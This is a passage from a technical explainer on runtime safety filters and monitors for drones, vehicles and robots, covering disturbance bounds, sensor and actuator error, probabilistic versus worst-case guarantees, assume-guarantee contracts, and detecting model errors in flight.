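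Without this restriction, the opponent could see the whole control sequence before choosing any wind, so the controller's ability to react would not count and the game would again test only whether a fixed plan exists. For the small plant, the opponent would look at u(0) + u(1) and push both times in the worse direction.

In *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025), the disturbance picks a strategy before the controller picks its inputs. That strategy contains a reply to every possible input, so at each moment the controller in effect moves first and the disturbance responds. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) notes that this concept of a strategy is more than 50 years old and includes strategies based on the current state or on delayed information.

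Modeling the wind as an opponent ensures that the calculation covers every sequence of disturbances the wind could produce, even though real wind has no strategy.

### How accurately the monitor knows the state

For simplicity, Yoon and colleagues assume the monitor knows the starting state exactly, although they say their method could allow for some uncertainty. Suppose the drone's measured position can be wrong by 2 m and its measured speed by 0.5 m/s. When the instruments show 8 m/s, the true speed may be 8.5 m/s, and the drone would then need 24.1 m to stop. With the 2 m position error added, the monitor must raise its alarm at a measured distance of 26.1 m, instead of the 21.3 m that would be enough if the measurements were exact. The speed error adds 2.8 m, more than the position error does, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

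Readings become inaccurate as they age. At 8 m/s, a position reading half a second old is wrong by 4 m. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, therefore lists fresh state estimates and justified error bounds among a safety filter's requirements.

If the sensor error has a known limit, the monitor can check every state consistent with the readings, and its result holds whatever the controller does. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, by Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, applies this approach to a simulated robot arm with five joints that had to stay out of a forbidden region. The error model combines a constant offset, for example from poor calibration, with scatter that changes with every reading. Averaging many readings reduces only the scatter. The monitor checks only for present violations, but a predictive monitor could start from the same set of possible states.

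The monitor can't miss a violation as long as the errors stay within their limits, and it missed none in about 700,000 events. But it can raise false alarms, because each reading makes the set more complicated to describe, and the monitor must regularly replace the set with a simpler one that is slightly too large. With the best single simplification method, it raised false alarms in 29.68% of the cases where the unsimplified set would have given none. Switching between methods cut this to between 1.76% and 5.08%.

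**Random errors.** When the error has no limit, the monitor can only be right with some probability, and a learned controller can wear that probability down without any intent to do so. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a filter that tests each proposed command separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. Many AI planners propose another command when the filter rejects one. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test errors are independent, the probability that one gets through is

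1 − 0.95^k

after k attempts. That is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The filter's error rate was correct for each command but said little about the command that the plant would finally carry out.

The remedy is to apply the probabilistic guarantee to the state estimate. The filter computes a set that contains the true state with a probability of, say, 95%, and accepts only commands that are viable from every state in the set. Whenever the set contains the true state, all acceptable commands are viable, so the risk does not grow with the number of commands the controller tries. Wan and colleagues prove that the filter must limit the probability that at least one acceptable command is unsafe. No weaker condition limits the risk for every possible controller, including one that knows the true state and picks the worst acceptable command.

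They also prove a limit that no filter can escape. Take two states that the sensors can't easily tell apart, and a command that is viable in one but not in the other. Let α be the probability that the filter accepts the command in the bad state, and β the probability that it refuses it in the good state. Let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

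α + β + δ ≥ 1

For the drone at 8 m/s, accelerating at the full 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds is viable from 31 m but not from 30 m. If the position error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 m, a single reading gives δ ≈ 0.2. A filter that accepts the command at 30 m at most 5% of the time must therefore refuse it at 31 m at least 75% of the time. A simple cutoff on the measured distance would refuse it 87% of the time. Averaging readings makes δ larger if their errors are independent, but not if they all share an unknown offset.

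*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) combines both kinds of assumption. It assumes hard limits on the wind and the sensor noise, and uses recorded data to bound the error in the estimated state. Jahanshahi and Chen took the largest estimation error from each of 500 simulated runs of a vehicle avoiding obstacles, then applied split conformal prediction, the method behind the spacecraft's recovery deadline. This gave a radius of 0.0742, which the largest error in a new run should stay within 95% of the time.

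The guarantee requires new runs to come from the same closed loop as the recorded ones. In this example, a different controller would not break the guarantee, because the vehicle and the estimator receive the same command and it cancels out of the error. However, a different pattern of disturbances would break it, because the estimator never uses the sensor readings to correct its velocity estimate, so disturbances accumulate in the velocity error. Jahanshahi and Chen drew the disturbances for their runs at random from −0.1 to 0.1, and the small radius indicates that they mostly cancelled. A steady disturbance of 0.1 is within the paper's limits but is not independent from one moment to the next, and it would push the velocity error past the radius in about 0.75 seconds and to 0.5 after five seconds.

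An attacker who falsifies sensor data follows no probability distribution, so no error rate applies. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) considers a filter that intervenes only when necessary, on a class of linear plants whose sensors are perfect unless attacked. He proves that the filter can withstand q corrupted channels if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine the quantities that matter for safety. For example, the filter can tolerate one falsified sensor if there are three separate position sensors, but none if there are only two.

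### What the actuators can deliver

If the brakes are weaker than the monitor assumes, a "viable" verdict can be false, as with the drone carrying a heavy payload. Even if the limits in U are correct, the actuators can fail to do what the controller commands. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) distinguishes the control a program chooses from its physical effect, which may differ when a wheel slips, for example. In the paper's model, the effect can be anything within a fixed distance of the choice.

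This makes the actuator error one more disturbance. If the drone's braking can differ from the command by up to 0.2 m/s², the worst net deceleration is 2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3 m/s², and the drone needs up to 24.6 m to stop.

Actuator delay is easier to overlook. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, and Yoon and colleagues, let each input take any value in its range at every step, so a plan may switch instantly from full acceleration to full braking. A real drone may have to tilt before it can brake. If braking builds evenly from zero to 2 m/s² over one second, the drone needs 26.7 m to stop in the worst wind, 5.3 m more than the monitor calculated, even though the 2 m/s² limit is accurate. The designer can correct this by adding the current acceleration to the state and limiting how fast it changes.

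### Worst-case, probabilistic and distributionally robust guarantees

A designer who doubts the assumed distribution can assume less about it, but then needs a larger margin. The increase can be calculated for the earlier example of the drone in random gusts, where the wind's total effect on the drone's position after five seconds has a standard deviation of 1.6 m.

| What the designer assumes about the wind | Margin needed | Guarantee for the fifth second |
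|---|---|---|
| every gust is within ±0.5 m/s² | 6.25 m | always safe |
| independent normal gusts with mean zero | 3.7 m | safe with probability 0.99 |
| the same, but each gust may differ from the model by up to 0.1 m/s² | 5.0 m | safe with probability at least 0.99 |
| only the mean and variance of the total effect | 16.0 m | safe with probability at least 0.99 |

The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance. Limiting the probability of failure to δ then requires a margin of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, which is 9.95 for δ = 0.01, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) derives safety conditions of this kind for designers who know the mean, the mean and variance, or only a set of samples. With samples alone, the guarantee is that the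 samples were representative with high confidence and that, if they were, the system is safe with high probability.

In this example, the worst-case margin is smaller than the margin based on only the mean and variance, so a hard limit on the disturbances is useful when it is correct. Mestres and colleagues object that such limits are rarely known in practice and make controllers too cautious.

The third row gives a *distributionally robust* guarantee, which covers every distribution within a certain distance of a nominal one. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers every distribution that can be reached from the nominal one by moving each possible noise sequence by at most β. If a noise sequence from the true distribution causes a failure, a nominal sequence within β of it must therefore cause a failure or come close to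 one. The paper's filter simulates many futures, typically 1,000, with noise from the nominal distribution and counts near failures as failures. It uses this count to calculate how long the main controller can safely run before the backup must take over.

The extra 1.3 m in the table protects the drone against any steady wind up to 0.1 m/s². The unmodelled tailwind of 0.2 m/s² from earlier would still lower the probability of safety, but only to about 0.94.

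Cherenson and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to get past two obstacles. It was safe in 24 of 25 runs, while four competing methods were safe in between one and seven. (For two of these methods, the count of unsafe runs includes those in which the solver found no solution.) But they built the nominal distribution by shifting every sample of the true one by β, so they knew that the assumption held, which a designer starting from flight data would not. The paper suggests tuning β when it is unknown, but then the formal guarantee no longer applies.

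A second test, with a simulated racing car, is closer to practice. Without the filter, the controller completed 92% of its half laps under normally distributed noise and 76% under more complicated noise based on the model's errors in recorded laps. With the filter, it completed 94% and 92%. The result is evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't demonstrate the theorem, because the filter looked only half a second ahead and relied on a slow backup controller that nobody had verified.

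### How small risks add up

A probability of 0.99 sounds reassuring for one check. If a flight consists of 1,000 independent stretches, each safe with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are safe is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

At 0.4 seconds per stretch, that flight lasts less than seven minutes. Real stretches are rarely independent, and the total risk could be much smaller if all the failures happened in the same few storms. Without knowing how the failures are related, the designer can only add the risks, and 1,000 times 1% is more than 100%, so the sum gives no guarantee.

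Mestres and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a controller. If, from every safe state, the controller satisfies their safety condition for the next step with probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps the system safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. To be 99% safe over 1,000 steps, a designer needs δ to be about 0.00001. If the noise is normally distributed, reducing δ from 0.01 to this level raises the margin from 2.3 standard deviations to 4.3, which many systems could tolerate. If the designer knows only the mean and variance, the margin rises from 10 standard deviations to 316. The 4.3 figure relies on the noise still being normal in the far tail, where a sample of 2,000 steps contains no evidence.

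No margin can guarantee safety forever if the noise is unbounded. In the small plant from earlier, let w be normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose the controller can always bring x back to 0 before the next disturbance. Each step then has a 0.27% chance of taking x outside the range −1.5 to 1.5. The chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps is about 7%, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Mestres and colleagues state that any system with unbounded noise will eventually leave its safe set with probability 1, so they aim for safety over a finite time. Their statement is too general, because a drone flying away from a single fence might never cross it. It does apply to a drone that must hover inside a closed boundary under normally distributed gusts.

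Cherenson and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each check separately and that the uncertainty compounds over repeated checks. Their results show this. When they allowed a failure probability of 0.5 per check, only 3 of 25 runs were safe, far fewer than half. With 0.1, 20 runs were safe, and with 0.05, 22 were. With 0.01, 24 runs were safe, but the backup was in control the whole time and the vehicle never reached its goal.

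## What if the controller's behaviour changes the disturbances?

Designers fix the disturbance set, or the distribution used instead, before the flight. If a different controller causes larger disturbances, a set that was adequate for the original controller may not cover them. The monitor would not detect this, because its verdict depends only on the state and the command.

### The exact condition

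A worst-case monitor doesn't need the disturbances to be exogenous. Its verdicts hold as long as

w(t) ∈ W at every step, whatever has happened so far and whatever u(t) is.

Inside W, the disturbance may react to the controller in any way, because the monitor's check already allows for every w in W.

In *Set-Based Adaptive Safety Control*, a student project at Berkeley, Akella, Anderson and Lovell (2019) built an override for a laboratory exercise in which students balance a pendulum on a motorised cart and sometimes drive the cart into a wall. They calculated the safe region for the cart alone. The attached pendulum pushes back on the cart, and the strength of this disturbance depends on how the student's controller moves the cart. The override still stopped the cart in every test, but Akella and colleagues never calculated a limit on the push. They only shrank the safe region by 5%, which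 was enough for the motions they tried and might not be for others.

A probabilistic monitor needs a stronger condition. For every step t and every set E of disturbance values,

P(w(t) ∈ E | x(0), w(0), …, w(t−1), u(0), …, u(t)) = D(E)

where D is the assumed distribution. In words, each new disturbance must keep its assumed distribution given the whole past and the present input. Combining these probabilities step by step gives the whole disturbance sequence the same distribution under every controller.

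Yoon and colleagues rely on the control inputs not affecting the disturbances when they choose the set Z_θ. They choose it once, before the monitor searches for a control sequence, and their proof uses P(z ∈ Z_θ) ≥ θ for whichever sequence the monitor finds. If the inputs affected the disturbances, that inequality could hold for one control sequence and fail for another.

The condition lets an adaptive controller use past disturbances in any way. A controller might measure each gust and cancel it one step later, so its inputs depend entirely on the wind. The next gust still has the same distribution, so the guarantee still holds.

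The words "and the present input" matter if the controller can detect a gust before it arrives. Suppose a filter accepts a command because the drone would stay safe in 99% of gusts. A controller with a forward-looking wind sensor might give this command only when one of the other 1% is about to arrive, so the command would fail every time. The distribution of wind given this command then differs from the assumed one, even though the controller has not changed the wind.

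### Model error that depends on the flying

W also has to cover errors in the plant model, which often depend on speed or on the manoeuvre. Yoon and colleagues fitted their error distribution to 800 seconds of flight under one autopilot, so the good fit they report is for the errors that occur under that autopilot.

Yoon and colleagues' model assumes that acceleration stays constant during each 0.4-second step. This is nearly true for an autopilot that changes its commands gently. But if a more aggressive autopilot switches from −2 to +2 m/s² halfway through a step, the drone's velocity ends up 0.8 m/s away from the prediction, even in the same weather. Yoon and colleagues kept the model fixed in their experiments, but they could refit it to nearly 2,000 data points in under 0.1 seconds, which is fast enough to do in flight. The refitted model would still lag behind a controller that had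 just changed.

A designer can instead let the disturbance set depend on the state and the input, replacing W with W(x, u). The filter's proof still holds if both the backup and the check on each command use the new set. Suppose wind and model error together can reach 0.3 + 0.025v m/s² at speed v, which is 0.5 m/s² at 8 m/s and 0.7 m/s² at 16 m/s. The drone brakes at 2 m/s², as before.

| Assumed limit on the disturbance | Distance to stop from 8 m/s | Distance to stop from 16 m/s |
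|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² at every speed | 21.3 m | 85.3 m |
| 0.7 m/s² at every speed | 24.6 m | 98.5 m |
| 0.3 + 0.025v m/s² | 20.4 m | 89.7 m |

A designer would get the first row from flights at up to 8 m/s. It is slightly too cautious at 8 m/s and unsafe at 16 m/s, where a monitor would classify a drone 87 m from the fence as viable although it might need 89.7 m to stop. The second row is safe at both speeds but wastes space, while the third is safe at both without wasting space.

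This bound makes the calculation harder, because the monitor can no longer subtract the disturbance before it evaluates any control input. If the bound grows in proportion to the size of the input, the search is still a linear program, with a few extra variables. A bound that depends on speed is harder to handle, because the speed depends on earlier disturbances. The designer also needs to know the errors at 16 m/s, which flights at 8 m/s don't reveal.

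### Pedestrians and other vehicles

Other people and machines can respond to the controlled vehicle itself. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe a pedestrian near a self-driving car by

y(t+1) = g(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t))

where y is the pedestrian's state, x and u are the car's state and input, and ν stands for the pedestrian's own intentions. Only ν is exogenous. A monitor that treats the pedestrian's whole movement as a random disturbance breaks the condition, because the movement depends on how the car drives.

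In their simulation, the pedestrian walks at a speed of 0.5 and also moves away from the car, faster when the car is closer. The extra speed is 0.1 when the car is 3 units away and 0.61 when it is 0.8 units away. The predictor ignores this reaction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues drew a tube around the predicted path, intended to contain the real path at least 90% of the time. When they sized the tube once and then changed the car's plan, the share of paths inside it fell to nearly zero. (This pedestrian steps away from the car, so leaving the tube need not mean a collision.)

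They widen the tube before each change of plan. The added width is the size of the change in the car's inputs multiplied by a constant that bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. With this widening, the tube kept its 90% coverage. The method needs a reliable value for the constant and a starting tube wide enough for the first plan.

Reactions don't always matter this much. In a second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions while training together. The five barely changed their behaviour when the first one's plan changed, and all the methods Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared, including those that ignored the reaction, avoided every collision.

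The error can also go in either direction. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that predict each other's paths and keep a safety region around each prediction. They sized the regions once, from recorded interactions, then had the vehicles drive with them. In a test with two vehicles, the other vehicle was outside its region only 0.3% of the time, when the target allowed 15%. The regions were so large that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. In a test with three vehicles, all using such regions, vehicles were outside their regions 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. Recalibrating the regions after each change of controller reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor reduced it to 7.1%.

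### Treating other agents as opponents

A worst-case monitor can allow for every movement a pedestrian could make within some speed limit, so it doesn't need to predict how the pedestrian will react. Its guarantee then covers a pedestrian who steps back, freezes or deliberately walks in front of the car.

Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s² and a pedestrian, who walks at no more than 2 m/s, stands 2 m from its lane. The pedestrian needs at least a second to reach the lane. At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.75 m to stop and covers 15 m in that second. If the pedestrian sets off when the car is 17 m away, the car can neither stop in time nor be sure of passing first. If we ignore the car's length and any reaction time, the car must slow to 12 m/s to be safe at every distance. If the pedestrian is 1 m from the lane, the limit falls to 6 m/s.

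The car would therefore have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement, most of whom do not intend to cross. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider this approach overly conservative. It also depends on the assumed walking speed. If the car startles the pedestrian into running at 5 m/s from 2 m away, the safe speed is only 4.8 m/s, and a guarantee based on 2 m/s no longer applies.

### Contracts between components

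Designers can also use an *assume-guarantee contract* when the other agent is a machine whose behaviour they can restrict. In the contract, they state what they assume about a component's inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs when the assumption holds. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) defines such a contract as a pair of sets, one of permitted input signals and one of permitted combinations of input and output.

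One component's guarantee can then serve as another's assumption. If a filter on a neighbouring drone limits its acceleration to 1 m/s², the first drone's designers can rely on that limit when they calculate W. The neighbour's engineers can replace its controller as long as the filter stays in place. The contract therefore limits how much a new controller can change the disturbances on the first drone.

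*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses contracts to keep a small ground rover from running out of power. One component chooses destinations and another steers. The steering component guarantees that returning to the last charging station will take no more energy than the rover has used since leaving it. The destination component assumes this, so it can determine when to turn back without a model of the steering software. If the rover leaves the station with 100 units of energy, it must turn back by the time it has used 50.

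Only the steering component's backup controller gives this guarantee, so the steering component must switch to its backup at the same moment that the destination component orders a return to the station. Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching*, and point out that an independent filter around each component would not be enough. They proved that, with coordinated switching, the rover never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle.

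### When circular promises are sound

In the rover's proof rule, one component guarantees something unconditionally, and another relies on it. When two drones share an airspace, each drone's guarantee may depend on the other's. Suppose engineers prove that drone A stays in the western half as long as drone B stays in the eastern half, and that B stays in the eastern half as long as A stays in the western half. Both statements could be true even if both drones left their halves, so together they don't prove that either drone stays in its half.

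The promises become sound if each one concerns the next step and relies only on what has already happened:

- If both drones have kept to their halves up to step t, A is in the western half at step t+1.
- If both drones have kept to their halves up to step t, B is in the eastern half at step t+1.

If both drones start in the correct halves, they stay there by induction, because neither can be the first to leave. Phan and colleagues set the timing explicitly by adding a one-tick delay wherever two components feed into each other.

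In continuous time there is no next step, and the argument can fail. Take two quantities that both start at zero and obey

dx/dt = √|y| and dy/dt = √|x|

Each of x and y stays at zero if the other does, yet x = y = t²/4 is also a solution. In that solution, both promises are broken at every moment after the start, and neither is broken first. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns against this kind of circular reasoning and refers to a counterexample whose dynamics are not *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that near some state there is no limit to how steeply the rate of change varies with the state, as happens with the square root at zero.

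The promised amounts must also be compatible. Suppose two drones hover close together, and each must accelerate to cancel the wind, which takes up to 0.3 m/s², plus the other's downwash. If the downwash is at most half of the other drone's acceleration in the previous step, both drones can stay within a limit of 0.6 m/s², because 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6. A limit of 0.5 m/s² would be too low, because each drone could need up to 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55 m/s². If the downwash could equal the other drone's full acceleration, no finite limit would work, because each drone's limit would have to be at least 0.3 m/s² higher than the other's.

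*Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) gives conditions for whole networks, including that each subsystem satisfies its own contract and that the assumptions about the outside world hold. Binny and Dixit prove that repeated recalibration converges under a condition like the one on the downwash. When the regions change, the other vehicles' reactions must change them again by a smaller amount.

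### Controllers that stay near the limit

A controller can also make failures more common without affecting the disturbances. Training for performance tends to produce controllers that use whatever margin the filter leaves. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated vehicle that had to stay within one unit of a central point but earned the most reward two units away. It learned to travel along the edge of the set of states from which it could still stop in time.

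It never crossed the limit from a viable start, but the simulated plant had no random disturbances. Flying like this is risky in gusty wind. In the random gusts of the previous section, the drone's position after five seconds has a standard deviation of 1.6 m. Suppose two autopilots repeatedly approach a fence in these gusts. In still air, one would be 8 m short of the fence at the fifth second and the other 3.7 m short, which is the smallest margin that gives a probability of 0.99.

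| Still-air margin | Risk per approach | Risk over 100 independent approaches | Risk per approach with an unmodelled tailwind of 0.2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | about 1 in 3 million | about 1 in 30,000 | 0.03% |
| 3.7 m | 1% | 63% | 23% |

A monitor set to θ = 0.99 correctly accepts both autopilots, and the gusts have the assumed distribution in both cases. But the second autopilot uses all of the permitted risk every time and, as the last column shows, is much more vulnerable to a mistake in the distribution. Designers should therefore assume that the controller will use all of the risk they permit for one check.

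### Learned controllers with learned plant models

Experiments on real and simulated robots show how these problems combine when the plant model is a neural network. In an early example, *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) used simulation to train a driving policy, a plant model, and a network that estimates current conditions, such as drag, from the latest states and actions. The policy and the plant model both adapt to this estimate. A filter then uses the plant model to change the policy's command only as much as safety requires.

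Xiao and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the filter's margin exceeds the largest prediction error over all states, actions and conditions. (The printed theorem subtracts the margin, but it should add it, as the filter does.) Part of the error grows with the size of the action, so they allow for the largest possible action. They acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to obtain and suggest estimating the margin from data.

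They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car that had to drive past an obstacle to a goal. Before the test, they adjusted the plant model using about 20,000 recorded steps from the real car, 0.1% of the amount used in simulation. In these recordings, fixed commands drove the car in circles on open ground with nothing attached. These are the shares of runs without a collision:

| What the car was dragging | Filter with adjusted model | Filter with unadjusted model | No filter, policy trained with a collision penalty |
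|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 34% | 25% |
| A cardboard box | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| A chair | 100% | 45% | 25% |

The first two columns used the same policy and filter design, so the large difference between their results comes from the plant model. The adjusted model also worked with a box and a chair that were new to it. However, the car still collided in a quarter of the runs with nothing attached, the condition in which Xiao and colleagues had recorded their data. The theorem rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed. Perhaps driving in circles on open ground did not reveal the errors that arise when a learned policy steers around an obstacle.

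In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) address this problem by keeping the controller where the model is reliable. They train several networks to predict the same plant and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the model may be wrong. The filter avoids failures and any states and actions on which the networks disagree too much. As the controller collects new data, the networks agree over a larger region, so the filter permits more states and actions.

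They tested this on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, training ten times on each. Failures during training were at least a hundred times rarer than with the three methods they compared it with, and the cart failed at most once in each training run. By the end, the cart was reaching states far from those in the initial data. The walker's permitted region grew less, and its performance stopped improving early. The method has no formal guarantee, since the networks can agree on a wrong answer.

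Zhang and colleagues tested whether a learned filter still works with a different controller. They froze a finished filter and trained a new policy to act through it. Safety was 99.98% in the task with the moving limit of viability described above and 100% in a simulated driving task. This is encouraging, but the new policies came from the same training algorithm and pursued the same goals as the old ones, so they may have behaved similarly.

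Another of their tests shows how much the filter depends on its training data. Normally, they let a backup policy take control some of the time during training, so that the filter also learns from actions the main policy would not choose. Without this data, average safety in the first task fell to 83.87%. The three training runs varied widely, so one bad run may account for most of the drop.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter to several existing vision-language-action models and gave the filter an exact simulator of the plant, which removed model error. Safety improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, and the filter made at most seven episodes unsafe in any combination. In one combination, however, safety rose only from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of the episodes were still unsafe even with a perfect plant model.

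## How are disturbance bounds obtained, and can a monitor notice that they are wrong?

The example drone's wind limit of 0.5 m/s² has so far been an assumption with no source. In practice, designers take such limits from engineering knowledge, recorded errors, or measurements during operation, and each source supports a different claim.

### Limits from engineering and from recordings

A disturbance bound can come from known physical facts. A railway's engineers, for example, know the steepest gradient on a line, so they know the most that gravity can add to a train's acceleration. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bound of this kind. An operator can also create one, for example by grounding drones when the forecast wind is too strong. The monitor's verdicts are true as long as the bound holds. Such bounds tend to be loose, because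 they cover the worst place on the line or the worst permitted weather.

Recorded errors usually give a tighter limit. Suppose a designer records 2,000 independent prediction errors, which takes about 800 seconds at 0.4 seconds per step, and uses the largest as the bound. If conditions stay the same, each new error has a 1 in 2,001 chance of exceeding it. Over the next 800 seconds, the expected number of violations is therefore

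2,000 × 1/2,001 ≈ 1

The largest of all 4,000 errors is equally likely to fall in either half, so the chance of at least one violation is 50%, whatever the shape of the distribution. To cut that chance to 1%, the designer would need n earlier errors, where 2,000/(n + 2,000) = 0.01. This gives n = 198,000, or 22 hours of flight.

A designer who can't wait 22 hours might set the bound 20% above the largest recorded error. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected number of violations in the next 800 seconds falls below 0.1. If large errors are more common, so that the chance of exceeding a value falls inversely with the cube of that value, the expected number is 0.58. The recording contains too few large errors to determine which case applies.

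One brief violation of the bound may do little harm to a drone with a large safety margin. But gusts persist, so violations tend to come in runs. For the same reason, 2,000 successive errors from one calm afternoon contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### Error bands from Gaussian processes

A single bound for all conditions is larger than necessary where the plant model is accurate. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function, can instead estimate the plant model's error at each state. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how similar the errors at two states are likely to be. The method then uses the recorded errors to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for the error at every state, including states the plant has never visited. The monitor can use a band of, say, two standard deviations around the mean as its disturbance set.

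*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2019) combines such bands with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Its filter overrides the learning controller near the edge of the safe region and when new observations reduce confidence in the model used to compute that region. A quadrotor learned to fly under this filter without crashing, and it retreated from a strong disturbance that researchers introduced mid-flight.

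If the kernel is right, the band contains the error at a given state with the stated probability. The kernel matters most where there are no data. Suppose that, before any flights, the designer expects errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². Precise measurements at 8 m/s then show no error. With a common kernel, the standard deviation at speed v is now

0.3 × √(1 − exp(−(v − 8)²/L²))

where L is the difference in speed over which the designer expects errors to stay similar. With L = 4 m/s, the two-standard-deviation band at 16 m/s is ±0.59 m/s². With L = 16 m/s, it is ±0.28 m/s². If this error were the only disturbance, the drone would need 91 m to stop from 16 m/s in the first case and 74.5 m in the second. Flights at 8 m/s can't tell the designer which value of L is right.

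Feng and colleagues argue that kernel-based guarantees are hard to interpret and depend on assumptions that are almost impossible to test by experiment. They prefer explicit constraints, such as a limit on how quickly a track's gradient can change. This limit is easier to check against a survey of the track, but someone still has to supply it.

| Source of the bound | What follows | What must be true first |
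|---|---|---|
| engineering limit | verdicts are true while the limit holds | the limit itself |
| largest of n recorded errors | the next error exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1) | the next error arises under the same conditions |
| Gaussian-process band | the band contains the error at a given state with the stated probability | the kernel describes the error correctly |
| last few seconds of motion | the bound fits the recent past | disturbances change slowly |

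### Checking the motion against the model

Whatever the source of the bound, a monitor can compare it with what happens. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, apply the technique described earlier for checking a neural network's commands to the plant's response as well. The safety proof covers any run that passes both checks:

1. The monitor checks each command against the permitted choices before it reaches the actuators.
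2. After the step, the monitor checks whether the model can explain the new measurements.
3. If either check fails, a fallback action takes over.

For the drone, step 2 amounts to calculating the disturbance that must have acted and testing whether it lies in W. Suppose the drone brakes at 2 m/s² from 8 m/s. After 0.4 seconds its speed should be between 7.0 and 7.4 m/s. If it is 7.5 m/s, the average disturbance was 0.75 m/s², so the bound of 0.5 m/s² is wrong.

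Sensor errors make small violations harder to detect. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, the monitor must accept any speed from 6.8 to 7.6 m/s. A steady tailwind of 0.9 m/s² makes the drone 0.36 m/s faster after one step than it would be in still air, within the 0.4 m/s the monitor now allows. If the readings are accurate, the drone passes this check at every step.

In their 2018 extension of ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer prove that checks on successive pairs of readings can miss drift that grows with the number of steps. They fix this by keeping a running estimate of the lowest and highest true values that fit the whole history of readings. After two steps, the drone's extra speed is 0.72 m/s, but wind and sensor errors within their limits can account for only 0.6 m/s. After three steps, no permitted combination of sensor errors could hide the tailwind.

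### Does the warning come before the harm?

All such checks can detect a wrong bound only after the disturbance has exceeded it. In Mitsch and Platzer's theorems, a bad command is always recoverable, because the fallback can replace it before it takes effect. A violation by the plant is recoverable if the fallback acts when the violation starts, but the monitor cannot detect the violation until the next measurement.

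ModelPlex's water tank example shows how a monitor can detect a model error in time or too late. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and the controller can change the flow once per second. At 5 litres, it chooses an inflow of 0.4 litres per second, and a second later the tank contains 5.6 litres instead of the predicted 5.4. The monitor detects the error, and there is plenty of time to close the valve. At 9.5 litres, the same choice and the same error would take the tank to 10.1 litres, so it would overflow before the monitor detected the error.

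The drone has the same problem. Suppose it coasts towards the fence at 8 m/s when the tailwind rises to a steady 1.0 m/s², twice the bound. With accurate sensors, the monitor detects this after one step of 0.4 seconds and orders full braking. By then the drone has covered 3.3 m and is flying at 8.4 m/s, so it needs another 35.3 m to stop.

| Distance from the fence when the wind rises | Result |
|---|---|
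| 45 m | the drone stops 6.4 m short |
| 35 m | the drone crosses, though it could have stopped if it had braked at once |
| 30 m | the drone crosses, and braking at once would not have saved it |

The original monitor classifies all three states as viable. The check rescues only the first drone, which had a large margin when the wind rose.

Requiring that margin everywhere, so that the drone enters only states from which it can still recover if the wind suddenly doubles, is the same as using a bound of 1.0 m/s² from the start. ModelPlex guarantees safety after a violation only if the deviation from the model is bounded, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit.

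Detection helps more if the designer can assume that disturbances grow slowly. Suppose the monitor accurately measures the present wind as 0.5 m/s², and the wind can strengthen by at most 0.05 m/s² each second. The drone then needs 22.8 m to stop from 8 m/s, compared with 32 m under a fixed bound of 1.0 m/s². The designer must know how fast the wind can change, but no longer needs to know how strong it will be in an hour. A sudden gust from behind a building would break this assumption.

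### How confident is the system in each assumption?

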